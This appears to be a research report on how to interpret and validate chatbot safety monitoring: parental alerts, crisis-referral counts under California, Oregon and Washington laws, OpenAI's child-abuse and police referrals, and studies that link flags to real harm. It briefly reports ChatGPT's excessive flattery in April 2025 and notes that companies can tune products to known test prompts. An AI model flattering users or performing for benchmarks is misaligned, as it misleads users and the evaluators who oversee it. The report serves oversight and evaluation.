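Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a single message is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework might trigger no alert on first mentioning suicide. But the accounts that triggered alerts were also on paid plans, while the new accounts were free, and their links had had weeks to become active. To separate these explanations, testers could link a set of free accounts, leave them for a day, use some for homework and others for sensitive topics, and then have the same crisis conversation on all of them.

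The test also cannot show where the system failed. ChatGPT's classifier might have flagged every conversation, and a later step might have blocked the alert. Common Sense Media saw only whether an alert arrived. The researchers in the Ash audit had the company's records, so they could distinguish a failure to flag a conversation from a failure to provide help.

### What seeded tests can show

Testers know the right answer in advance and can check the whole system, from the first message to the email a parent receives, without reading anyone's private conversations. A single failure on an explicit statement proves such failures can happen.

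Testers can also repeat the same prompts after an update, as Common Sense Media did with 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the ChatGPT for Teens update to 23% afterwards. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same period, so the new teen settings may not have caused the drop.

Harmless prompts can reveal false alarms. In the same assessment, psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one. The test of parental alerts on new accounts had no harmless conversations, so a system that alerted parents after every message would have passed.

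A classifier's test results apply to real users only if the test cases resemble what those users write. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of explicit disclosures and 30% of veiled ones. A test made up entirely of explicit disclosures would put its sensitivity at 90%, but if half of real users' disclosures were veiled, its true sensitivity would be 60%. One Ash user typed two letters and another wrote in coloured symbols, and testers would be unlikely to think of either.

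Tests of Ash on prewritten prompts show how much a result can depend on wording and scoring. On ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, 0.4% of its replies were harmful, but 10% were after the testers added that the request was for a presentation. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failures were far more common in such tests than in real use, but the tests and the audit of real use measured different things. The tests left out the safety classifier and scored what Ash said, whereas the audit measured whether users received crisis resources.

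The paper's range of failure rates includes a score that doesn't measure failure. On 30 questions related to suicide, Ash answered directly 11% of the time. About four-fifths of those direct answers were to three requests for help, such as what someone with suicidal thoughts should do, and answering those directly is often right.

Seeded tests also cannot estimate how many real teenagers are in danger, because the testers decide how many cases to create. They cannot show how many of those teenagers the alerts could reach, either. Teenagers without a linked parent get no parental alerts, and those who register as adults may never enter teen mode. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from adult accounts while talking like young teenagers, and that ChatGPT never switched them to teen mode,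 even after they said they were 13. If OpenAI published a count of parental alerts without the number of linked accounts, a rise might mean only that more parents had signed up.

Companies can also tune their products to known test prompts. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* acknowledges that a product can score higher on a benchmark without becoming safer. The organization's Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the ChatGPT test, takes money from some of the companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full control over what it publishes.

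Seeding could help with the largest gap in the Ash audit. Clinicians could write 100 veiled disclosures, and the researchers could mix them in with the real sessions before running the judge. If the judge flagged only 60 of them, the lack of flags on the other 9,000 or so sessions would be weak evidence that nobody in those sessions was at risk.

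## Counts of crisis referrals, child-abuse reports and police referrals

Few outsiders will be able to search a company's logs for missed cases. They are more likely to see counts of what the company did after a flag: how often its chatbot pointed someone to a crisis line, how many reports it sent to the US clearing house for child abuse, and how often it contacted the police. Like a trigger rate, these counts omit the cases that the classifier missed, and they also depend on each company's rules for acting on a flag.

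### Three state laws

In October 2025, California passed the first of the state laws that require such counts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol for referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will post data from the reports online.

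Oregon and Washington followed in March 2026. The table draws on the California act, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and Gluck's chart in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What operators count | Crisis referral notifications | Crisis referrals | Crisis referral notifications |
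| Period | Preceding calendar year | Preceding calendar year | Preceding calendar year |
| Where the count appears | Annual report to a state office, which posts the data | Public website, by 31 December each year | Operator's website and app |
| Standard for detection | "Evidence-based methods" | "Evidence-based methods" | "Reasonable methods" |
| Eating disorders included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
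| Number of users or conversations | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Error rates | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Not required |

In California, an operator cannot add the missing figures to its report, because the report "shall include only" the referral count and the protocols. The same section of the law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but they cannot include the results in the report. They can still publish them elsewhere.

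*The Rest of the West* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that the definitions in California and Washington depend on what a system can do, so the laws may cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. California's law also does not specify whether the count covers only Californians, which leaves a large ambiguity for a product used worldwide. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and California has about 39 million residents, so a worldwide count could easily be twenty times the Californian one.

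It is also unclear what counts as a notification. An operator that counted only its classifier's banners would leave out the crisis lines that the chatbot mentions in its own replies. The chatbot Ash mentioned crisis lines in nearly all the at-risk sessions that its classifier missed.

The first figures will also be hard to compare because they may cover periods before the laws took effect. Oregon's first report is due by 31 December 2027, and the "calendar year preceding the report" would then be 2026. Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* raises the same problem for Washington, where it is unclear whether operators must count notifications from before 2027. An Oregon count for the whole of 2027 may not appear until the end of 2028, so these figures cannot give timely warning of harm.

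### What an earlier California draft would have counted

As it stood in July 2025, SB 243 would have required different numbers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 243* (2025), operators would have had to report each year how many times they detected suicidal ideation by users and how many times a chatbot brought up suicidal ideation or actions with a user. Independent auditors would have regularly checked each operator's compliance, and the operator would have had to publish a summary of the findings.

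The California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry and the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.AI supported that version. Trade organisations including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it.

The draft would have counted what users wrote separately from what the chatbot wrote, a distinction the final law dropped. But in the chatbot count, asking a despairing user "Are you thinking about suicide?", as clinicians often recommend, would have counted the same as encouraging the user to die.

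Even the draft did not require operators to report error rates or the number of conversations. Its audits concerned compliance with the law, so an operator with a poor classifier might have passed. But an auditor inside the company could have found out how it produced its figures, and the final law gives nobody that access.

### The case for publishing referral counts

Lines for Life, an Oregon nonprofit that runs a crisis line for teenagers, campaigned for Oregon's law. Its *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) argues that the counts will create "a public record of whether platforms are connecting people to help" and let the state measure the effect of the safeguards over time. It also says the data will go to the Oregon Health Authority. According to a summary from the Oregon Legislative Assembly, the bill as introduced would have sent the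 data there, and the agency would have published an overview of all operators' figures. But under the final law each operator posts its own figures, so anyone who wants to compare them has to collect them first.

The first half of the argument is partly right, because a count can show that an operator barely refers anyone. If a companion app with ten million weekly users reported twelve referrals in a year, its protocol would almost certainly be failing. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, about 15,000 of those users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. The app's users might differ from ChatGPT's, but hardly by enough to explain so few referrals.

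The claim about measuring real-world impact is weaker. Lines for Life cites a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that linked the launch of the 988 crisis line to 11% fewer youth suicide deaths than projected. The study was about the line itself, and a chat notification can help in the same way only if the person then calls or texts. None of the three laws requires operators to find out how often that happens.

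### Equal risk, unequal counts

Two operators whose users are at equal risk can report very different numbers. Suppose each has one million conversations in a year, of which 1,500 involve someone at risk of suicide. One operator uses the classifier from the earlier examples, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The other sets a lower threshold, which raises sensitivity to 95% but lowers specificity to 99.5%.

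Operators can also choose how often to repeat a notification, as Anthropic does with its banner. Assume here that a correctly flagged conversation contains five flagged messages and a wrongly flagged one contains a single flagged message. The yearly count of notifications would be:

| | One notification per conversation | One after every flagged message |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 2,200 | 7,000 |
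| Lower threshold | 6,400 | 12,100 |

The highest count is five and a half times the lowest, but the lower threshold reaches only 19% more of the conversations in which someone is at risk (1,425 instead of 1,200). It also interrupts about 5,000 harmless conversations instead of 1,000. Two of the counts, 7,000 and 6,400, are close even though they come from opposite policies. Dividing by the number of conversations would not help, because both operators have the same number.

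A February 2026 draft from the Oregon Legislative Assembly would have required chatbots to keep giving referrals until the user stopped expressing suicidal or self-harm thoughts. The final version instead requires "additional intervention" for users who continue to express such thoughts, and leaves operators to design it from clinical best practice. This is probably better for users, who gain little from seeing the same phone number repeatedly, but it makes referral counts less comparable between operators.

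Counting each notified user once would remove the effect of repeat notifications. The count would still depend on the threshold, and readers could detect that effect only from error rates.

### OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse

Companies have published counts of child-abuse reports for longer. In the United States, these reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC reviews each report and passes it to the police. OpenAI files a report when it identifies child sexual abuse material or a child in danger on its services.

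The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's half-yearly report, and the 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The 2024 figures come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), a summary of press coverage.

| January to June | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 947 | 75,027 | 126,597 |
| Pieces of content | 3,252 | 74,559 | 126,226 |
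| Pieces per report | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Reports grew 79-fold in the first year but content grew 23-fold, because the average report contained about three pieces of content in 2024 and one in 2025. At the 2024 ratio, the 2025 content would have filled about 21,700 reports. OpenAI may have changed how it files reports, or it may have found a different kind of case. In the second year reports and content both rose by 69%, so the way OpenAI grouped content cannot explain that increase.

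Growth in use might explain the rise in reports. If ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in the first half of 2026 and about 530 million a year earlier, the number of reports per user would not have changed. Weekly users are a crude measure of exposure, because people who only use text give an image classifier nothing to flag. The number of images that people uploaded or generated would be a better denominator.

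New features can add reports even if people use the old ones in the same way. OpenAI released its video app Sora in September 2025, so reports from Sora could appear only in figures for the second half of that year or later.

Better detection would also raise the count, by finding abuse that the company previously missed. But a more precise classifier can lower the number of flags. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier. The company estimated that, on images users had uploaded, it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag about 520 and still find about 300. The share of flagged images that showed abuse (the positive predictive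 value) would rise from 30% to 58%. The number of flags would fall by almost half even though children were no safer, and the number of confirmed cases would stay about the same.

Companies that tried the tool early reported accuracy figures that measure different things. At one, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another reported that one flagged case in four led to a ban, which reflects its rules for banning people as well as the classifier's accuracy. A third found that the tool detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualise children. That last figure is the tool's sensitivity to only one kind of material, so it cannot be combined with the other two to correct OpenAI's own count.

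Alongside the classifier, OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find abusive material. The company removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Someone who would have tried ten times in an evening may now try only once, so later counts could fall even if just as many people make a first attempt.

Finally, OpenAI says that it may submit several reports about one user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports on the most serious cases. The 126,597 reports are therefore not a count of offenders, victims or distinct images. They do show that OpenAI found and reported far more material than a year earlier. To tell whether abuse had become more common relative to use, readers would need the number of distinct users reported, the number of images scanned and, for each change of detection tool, a sample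 run through both the old and new tools.

### The national surge in AI-related reports

NCMEC's national totals for AI-related reports have also risen steeply. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives 4,700 for 2023 and more than 400,000 for 2025, citing the research institute Childlight, which used NCMEC's data. Briefly's summary gives a 1,325% rise from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 67,000 reports in 2024 and about six times as many in 2025.

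Much of this total is hard to interpret. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, more than 133,000 of the 2025 reports indicated a link to generative AI but lacked enough information to show how anyone had used it. If NCMEC and Childlight counted on the same basis, these reports make up about a third of the total. Another 3,000 involved other forms of exploitation, such as grooming through chat.

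A few companies can also shift the national figure by themselves. OpenAI's reports for the first half of 2025 would make up almost a fifth of 400,000 if NCMEC classed all of them as AI-related. Some of those reports may concern old photographs that users uploaded to ChatGPT, in which case AI played no part in the original abuse.

A company may also file reports when it scans images it has collected to train a model. Such a scan finds material that was already circulating, regardless of what assistant users do, and one scan of a very large collection could add more reports in a year than all misuse by users. The total of 400,000 does not separate these two sources, so it cannot show how much of the 2025 surge, if any, came from one company's scan. A breakdown by company and by how each one found the material would show this.

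Changes in the law also affect CyberTipline counts. In 2024 the REPORT Act began requiring online platforms to report child sex trafficking. Platforms had made 8,480 such reports in 2023, and NCMEC lists a rise of 323% on its page of data for 2025. NCMEC attributes the growth directly to the act and says the new figures more realistically reflect how many children traffickers sell online. An increase in AI-related reports could likewise come from better reporting of crimes that were already happening.

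### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated tools flagged a ChatGPT account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. Several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI closed the account. Its owner opened another and kept using ChatGPT. In February 2026 she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

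The classifier and the reviewers both worked as intended in this case, eight months before the attack. A table of enforcement statistics would show one flagged account, one ban and no police referral, with nothing to suggest a problem. The use that prompted the ban also continued after it, so a count of closed accounts is a poor measure of how many dangerous people a company has stopped from using its product.

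The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Other people presumably wrote equally graphic things that month and never hurt anyone, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many. The company's rule at the time may also have been too narrow to cover this case. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes a policy under which reviewers could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others, and it is hard to call an attack eight months away imminent. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

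That month, a day before seven lawsuits from victims' families became public, OpenAI described its current criteria. It still notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk, but it no longer requires the user to have stated the target, means and timing of an attack. It investigates cases with signs of serious danger more deeply, using structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.

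Looser criteria raise the number of referrals even when the number of dangerous people stays the same. Suppose 1,000 cases reach final review in a quarter, and 20 involve someone who would otherwise carry out an attack. Strict criteria might lead to 50 referrals that include 10 of the 20, and looser criteria to 200 referrals that include 16. The count quadruples, while the police learn of six more people who would have attacked and 144 more who would not have.

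### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement omitted the countries and agencies involved, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests or charges, the total for any earlier quarter, and the number of users or conversations. Using the 900 million weekly users in February as a rough denominator gives about one referral for every four or five million users. Without a total for an earlier quarter, outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria changed the number of referrals.

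OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a farmer in Brazil, whom police arrested and accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian case is still in dispute, and even two clear-cut cases out of more than 200 could not show how often referrals are justified.

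Further product changes will make trends in referral counts harder to interpret. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. A conversation that ends early may never contain the detail that would have led to a referral. A drop in referrals in 2027 could therefore mean that fewer people were planning violence, or that more conversations ended before users revealed their plans.

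OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, so it could at least add a second quarter to compare with the first. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to any particular metrics, including referral counts by country, account bans or the number of conversations ChatGPT ended.

### The limits of human review

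Human reviewers read the flagged conversation before every police referral, and there may be too few reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to handle.

A team at full stretch puts a ceiling on the referral count. In this example, reviewers can read 1,000 flagged conversations a day and refer one in 450 of those they read to the police, over a quarter of 90 days:

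| Flagged per day | Read per day | Referrals per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

Between the second and third rows, the number of threats doubles but the number of referrals stays the same. If the company then doubled the team, referrals would rise to 400, and outsiders might attribute the increase to a wave of violence rather than to the extra staff.

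Even a slight shortage of reviewers causes delay. If 1,100 flagged conversations arrive each day and the team reads 1,000, the backlog reaches 9,000 after 90 days and a new conversation waits nine days for review, which is far too long for an imminent threat. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first would shorten the wait for the most explicit threats, but the team might never get to a veiled threat with a low score. Publishing the median delay and the number of unreviewed flags with the referral count would show readers when the team had fallen behind.

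### What published counts reward

Once a count is public, a company has reason to care how people interpret it. Lines for Life would take a high number of crisis referrals as a sign that a platform connects people to help, but a newspaper could present the same number as evidence that the platform is full of suicidal users and that parents should avoid it.

A company that feared such an article could raise its threshold. In the example of the two operators, moving from the lower threshold to the higher one, with one notification per conversation, cuts the count from 6,400 to 2,200. It also leaves 225 more at-risk conversations without a notification, and those do not appear in any statistic that the three states require. Companies have a similar incentive with child-abuse reports, since one that scans fewer uploads will file fewer reports and appear to have less abuse on its service than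 one that searches thoroughly.

Fear of lawsuits, by contrast, gives operators a reason to make more referrals. In California and Oregon, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If courts treat a missed referral as a violation, operators will want to show a crisis line at even slight signs of distress, because an unnecessary banner carries no comparable penalty. Washington's inclusion of eating disorders could increase referrals further, since FPF warns that companies may struggle to tell dangerous talk about food from ordinary questions about nutrition. It is too early to know which pressure is stronger, because California's first reports are not due until mid-2027.

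Over-referral is most serious when it leads to a police visit. A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk situations. FPF notes that the bill raised significant concerns about privacy and users' safety before it failed to become law. After Tumbler Ridge, a company has strong reason to fear not referring a case. A mistaken referral mostly harms the person the police visit, and a higher referral count may make the company look vigilant.

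Publishing estimates of both kinds of error would reveal either strategy. In the example, the operator with the higher threshold would report about 300 at-risk conversations that received no notification and 1,000 harmless ones that did. The operator with the lower threshold would report about 75 and 5,000. Neither could lower one figure by moving its threshold without raising the other. Both would have to pay people to label flagged and unflagged conversations, and a regulator would have to check the labels, because companies could otherwise manipulate these figures too. California would also have to amend SB 243 to include these estimates in the law's annual reports.

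## Checking flags against harm outside the conversation

Error rates based on labelled conversations measure how often a classifier agrees with the people who labelled them, but not what happened to the users afterwards. That requires evidence from outside the chat, such as interviews, hospital records or deaths. The easiest such evidence to get is a database of publicly reported AI incidents. In 2026, two research groups examined how much can be learned from these databases.

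### Separating harm from use and publicity

Reported incidents can increase because each use of an AI system is more likely to cause harm, because people use AI systems more, or because journalists cover more of what goes wrong. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to separate these causes. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and the period covered. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods. If exposure rises, the trend is "escalating" when harm per use also rises and "mitigating" when harm per use falls. If the analyst cannot determine the direction from the evidence, the trend is "unclassifiable".

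The worked example again uses US conversations in which users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and compares 2024 with 2025. Exposure is the number of these conversations, and harm is the number in which the AI responds badly.

Incident reports give only a minimum for harm. The AI Incident Database, which collects news stories, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two entries that did not describe single cases. One of them was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so publishing a prevalence estimate helped create the apparent increase in harm. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a similar OECD database, lists a Danish study as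 an incident or hazard of February 2026, although the hospital notes in that study ended in June 2025.

The framework's main estimates combine published figures. The number of weekly US users is ChatGPT's weekly users times the US share, scaled up to include other companies' products. This gives 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Estimated exposure is that number times OpenAI's 0.15% rate for signs of suicidal planning or intent. Estimated harm is exposure times the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests, which was roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

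| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harm (conversations with a bad reply) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The verdict is "mitigating", with medium confidence. A simulation that allowed for errors in all four estimates gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The assumed error sizes, a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure, were rough judgements.

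These results depend on OpenAI's figures more than the medium confidence suggests. The framework applies one rate from October 2025 to all 24 months, so exposure triples only because the number of users does. The estimate would not have changed if a growing share of users had become suicidal. The fall in harm per use comes entirely from OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, and the framework assumes that other companies' products improved at the same pace. The results therefore can't serve as an independent check on OpenAI's flags.

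Yearly totals also don't show how harm changed within 2025. With the same inputs, harmful conversations would have reached about 640,000 a month in July and fallen to about 130,000 by December. The framework shows harm rising in 2025, although its own assumptions imply that harm was falling steeply at the end of the year. According to its paper, the method cannot detect a spike and reversal within one period.

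### Correcting for late reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose following incidents month by month instead. They want to place each type of incident in one of six phases, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. Recent months always look too quiet, because some incidents have happened but have not yet reached the database. The correction, which epidemiologists call nowcasting, is:

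estimated incidents = incidents reported so far / share of reports expected by now

Abraham and colleagues use past reporting delays to estimate the share of incidents already reported. For self-driving cars, their fitted curve implies that half of all incidents reach the database within about 17 days and 59% within 30 days. If six incidents were known after 30 days, the estimated total would therefore be about ten. A few reports arrive so late that the average delay is 170 days. The correction covers only the latest six months, although the curve implies that nearly a fifth of reports take longer than that to arrive.

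Nowcasting assumes that future reporting delays will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for suicides linked to chatbots. A widely publicised lawsuit could lead other families to look through old chats and report deaths from years earlier. Nowcasting also cannot account for incidents that nobody ever reports.

Abraham and colleagues could test the media-based database against better data for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The correlation between incidents in the database and official collisions was only 0.12. Shifting one series by two months raised it to 0.20, still not statistically significant, so late reporting does not explain the mismatch. When they used each source separately to sort the months into phases, the two classifications agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

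Media reports and the official record disagreed most after the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023. Media-reported incidents rose as coverage increased, while Cruise's collisions in the official record fell almost to zero. Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models cannot determine the phase from incident reports alone. They want expert panels to interpret the reports and researchers to check them against administrative records. No agency collects an equivalent record of harm among chatbot users.

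### Six kinds of outside evidence

Several other kinds of evidence could help validate flags, and each captures a different harm:

| Evidence | Harm it captures | Typical delay | Whom it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User surveys | Distress and bad experiences, in users' own words | Weeks to months | People who decline, forget or conceal | Contact with users, and their flags |
| Clinical interviews | A clinician's judgement of current risk | Hours to weeks | People who do not answer | Consent, clinicians, and users' flags |
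| Health records | Illness that clinicians diagnosed or noted | Months | People outside care, and patients whom nobody asked about chatbots | Consent to link accounts with records |
| Emergency visits | Acute crises and injuries | Days | Most people who attempt suicide | The same linkage, with hospitals that report quickly |
| Deaths | Fatal injury | Months or longer | Everyone who survives | Linkage to a death register |
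| Reports from users | Problems that users blame on the assistant | Days | People who notice no problem or never report it | A reporting channel and usage figures |

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This measures what teenagers believe a chatbot did. They may have remembered a clumsy reply as encouragement, or failed to recognise encouragement they received. Comparing each teenager's answer with their chats would show how often the two agree, but this is impossible because the survey was anonymous.

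For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), Sehgal, Folk and colleagues recruited 766 people who donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in a standard depression questionnaire. About a quarter had at least moderate symptoms. Even in that group, only 5.7% of the average person's conversations concerned mental health, compared with 3.1% for the other participants.

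A model trained on the participants' language could barely tell the groups apart. Given one person from each, it would rank the more depressed person higher 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified 49% of people with at least moderate symptoms, and 34% of the people it picked out had such symptoms. A classifier built to detect explicit talk of suicide should do better at that task, but a company that used such language to estimate depression among its users would get a poor estimate.

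In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) combined a questionnaire, conversation alerts and clinical interviews in the same users. They gave the questionnaire to 650 users of Sona, a wellbeing chatbot, who all had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Of these, 133 reported recent thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Over the next 30 days, a classifier run on finished conversations raised 50 alerts.

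Clinicians tried to contact all 172 people with a questionnaire or conversation alert and reached 73. They completed 71 assessments, of which 42% were negative. Only one assessment found current suicidal thoughts, and it followed a questionnaire alert, not a conversation alert.

Glasner and colleagues aimed to test whether the procedure was workable, so they establish little about the classifier's accuracy among users. They do not report how many of the 133 people also triggered a conversation alert, or the results of the assessments that followed conversation alerts. Clinicians did not interview a random sample of people without alerts. The classifier caught all 58 cases of active suicidal thoughts in a set of expert-labelled dialogues, but that result does not measure how many Sona users had such thoughts and never typed them.

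### What hospital notes have shown

Two studies searched clinical notes for harm linked to chatbots. One covered 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and is summarised in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers found 28 patients in whom chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychotic symptoms, or about one in 7,700. In 18, the chatbot had amplified distorted beliefs that the patient already held. In three who previously had no symptoms, it appeared to have set them off. In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) reports that 61% of the cases involved a first episode of psychosis.

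In the Danish study, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes were compatible with harm from chatbots, mostly worsened delusions. That is 0.07%, which coincidentally matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Danish figure covers possible harm among psychiatric patients over the whole study period, while OpenAI's covers possible symptoms among all users in one week.

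Both studies probably missed many cases, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if someone mentions it and a clinician writes it down. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, adds that some patients disclose that they used a chatbot but not what they told it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, told NR Times that part of the increase in such notes probably reflects greater awareness among staff (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*). Neither study reports whether a safety classifier had flagged the patients' chats.

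Counts of emergency visits would depend less on whether staff ask about chatbots, since hospitals record an overdose whether or not they ask. Deaths are too rare for most studies. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* gives the US suicide rate for 2022 as 14.2 per 100,000, so a study following 100,000 typical users for a year would include about 14 suicides. If 0.3% of people flagged for suicidal thoughts eventually died by suicide, as in the non-psychiatric cohorts that McHugh and colleagues pooled, 1,000 flagged users would include three deaths over years of follow-up.

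Reports from users arrive fastest. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that complaints on social media helped OpenAI notice ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025 and withdraw the update responsible about a week later. They propose a permanent channel modelled on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which an unusual cluster of reports prompts an investigation. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Such a channel could draw attention to a problem that a classifier was not built to detect, but it would provide little information about how common the problem is, because nobody knows what share of affected users report.

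### A feasible validation study

A company and an independent research team could test flags against clinical interviews in seven steps:

1. They define the condition in advance, for example suicidal thoughts in the past week as judged in a standard interview, and record the exact classifier version and threshold.
2. The company invites a random sample of users, regardless of flags. It asks permission to use the previous week's conversations, so that knowing about the study cannot change what people wrote.
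3. A data manager who does no interviews draws flagged and unflagged participants at known rates, including a much larger share of the flagged ones.
4. Everyone receives the same short questionnaire within days. Clinicians interview all who screen positive and a random sample of the rest, without seeing flags or chats. They ask about chatbot use only after recording their judgement, and they help anyone in danger.
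5. Statisticians weight the results by the sampling rates and calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, overall and by language and age.
6. With separate consent, researchers check hospital records and death registers a year later.
7. After each major update, the company scores the same conversations with both versions, and the team interviews a fresh sample.

Suppose 200,000 users consent, and 2,000 of them had suicidal thoughts that week. The classifier flags 400 users, 300 of whom had such thoughts. It misses the other 1,700, many of whom wrote nothing about suicide. Its sensitivity for users with suicidal thoughts is 15%, although it might catch nearly every explicit statement.

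Assessing 3,000 unflagged users would find about 26 missed cases, enough to place the sensitivity between roughly 11% and 21% if the assessments of flagged users are complete. Clinicians would need to interview only the users who screened positive on the questionnaire and perhaps 300 of those who screened negative. In an earlier Sona cohort, which Glasner and colleagues did not select for symptoms, 13% screened positive. At that rate, about 390 of the 3,000 would screen positive. The sensitivity interval would widen somewhat if the questionnaire missed many cases.

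Non-response threatens the estimate more than having too few interviews. If clinicians reached only 42% of the 400 flagged users, as with Sona's alerts, they would assess 168 people. If 126 of those were true cases, the positive predictive value would appear to be 75%, but it could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the users they missed was a case, to 90%, if all were. Text messages, evening calls and payment for participants' time would probably improve the study more than extra clinicians would.

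Separate results for each language and age group would require many more people. Six groups, such as teenagers and adults in three languages, would need about 18,000 unflagged participants to reach the same precision in each. A company could pool several rounds or choose the most important comparisons in advance. It would also need to test the questionnaire in each language, because errors caused by a poor translation could be mistaken for classifier errors. Requiring a parent's permission would exclude some teenagers who hide their distress at home, and flags may be most valuable for them.

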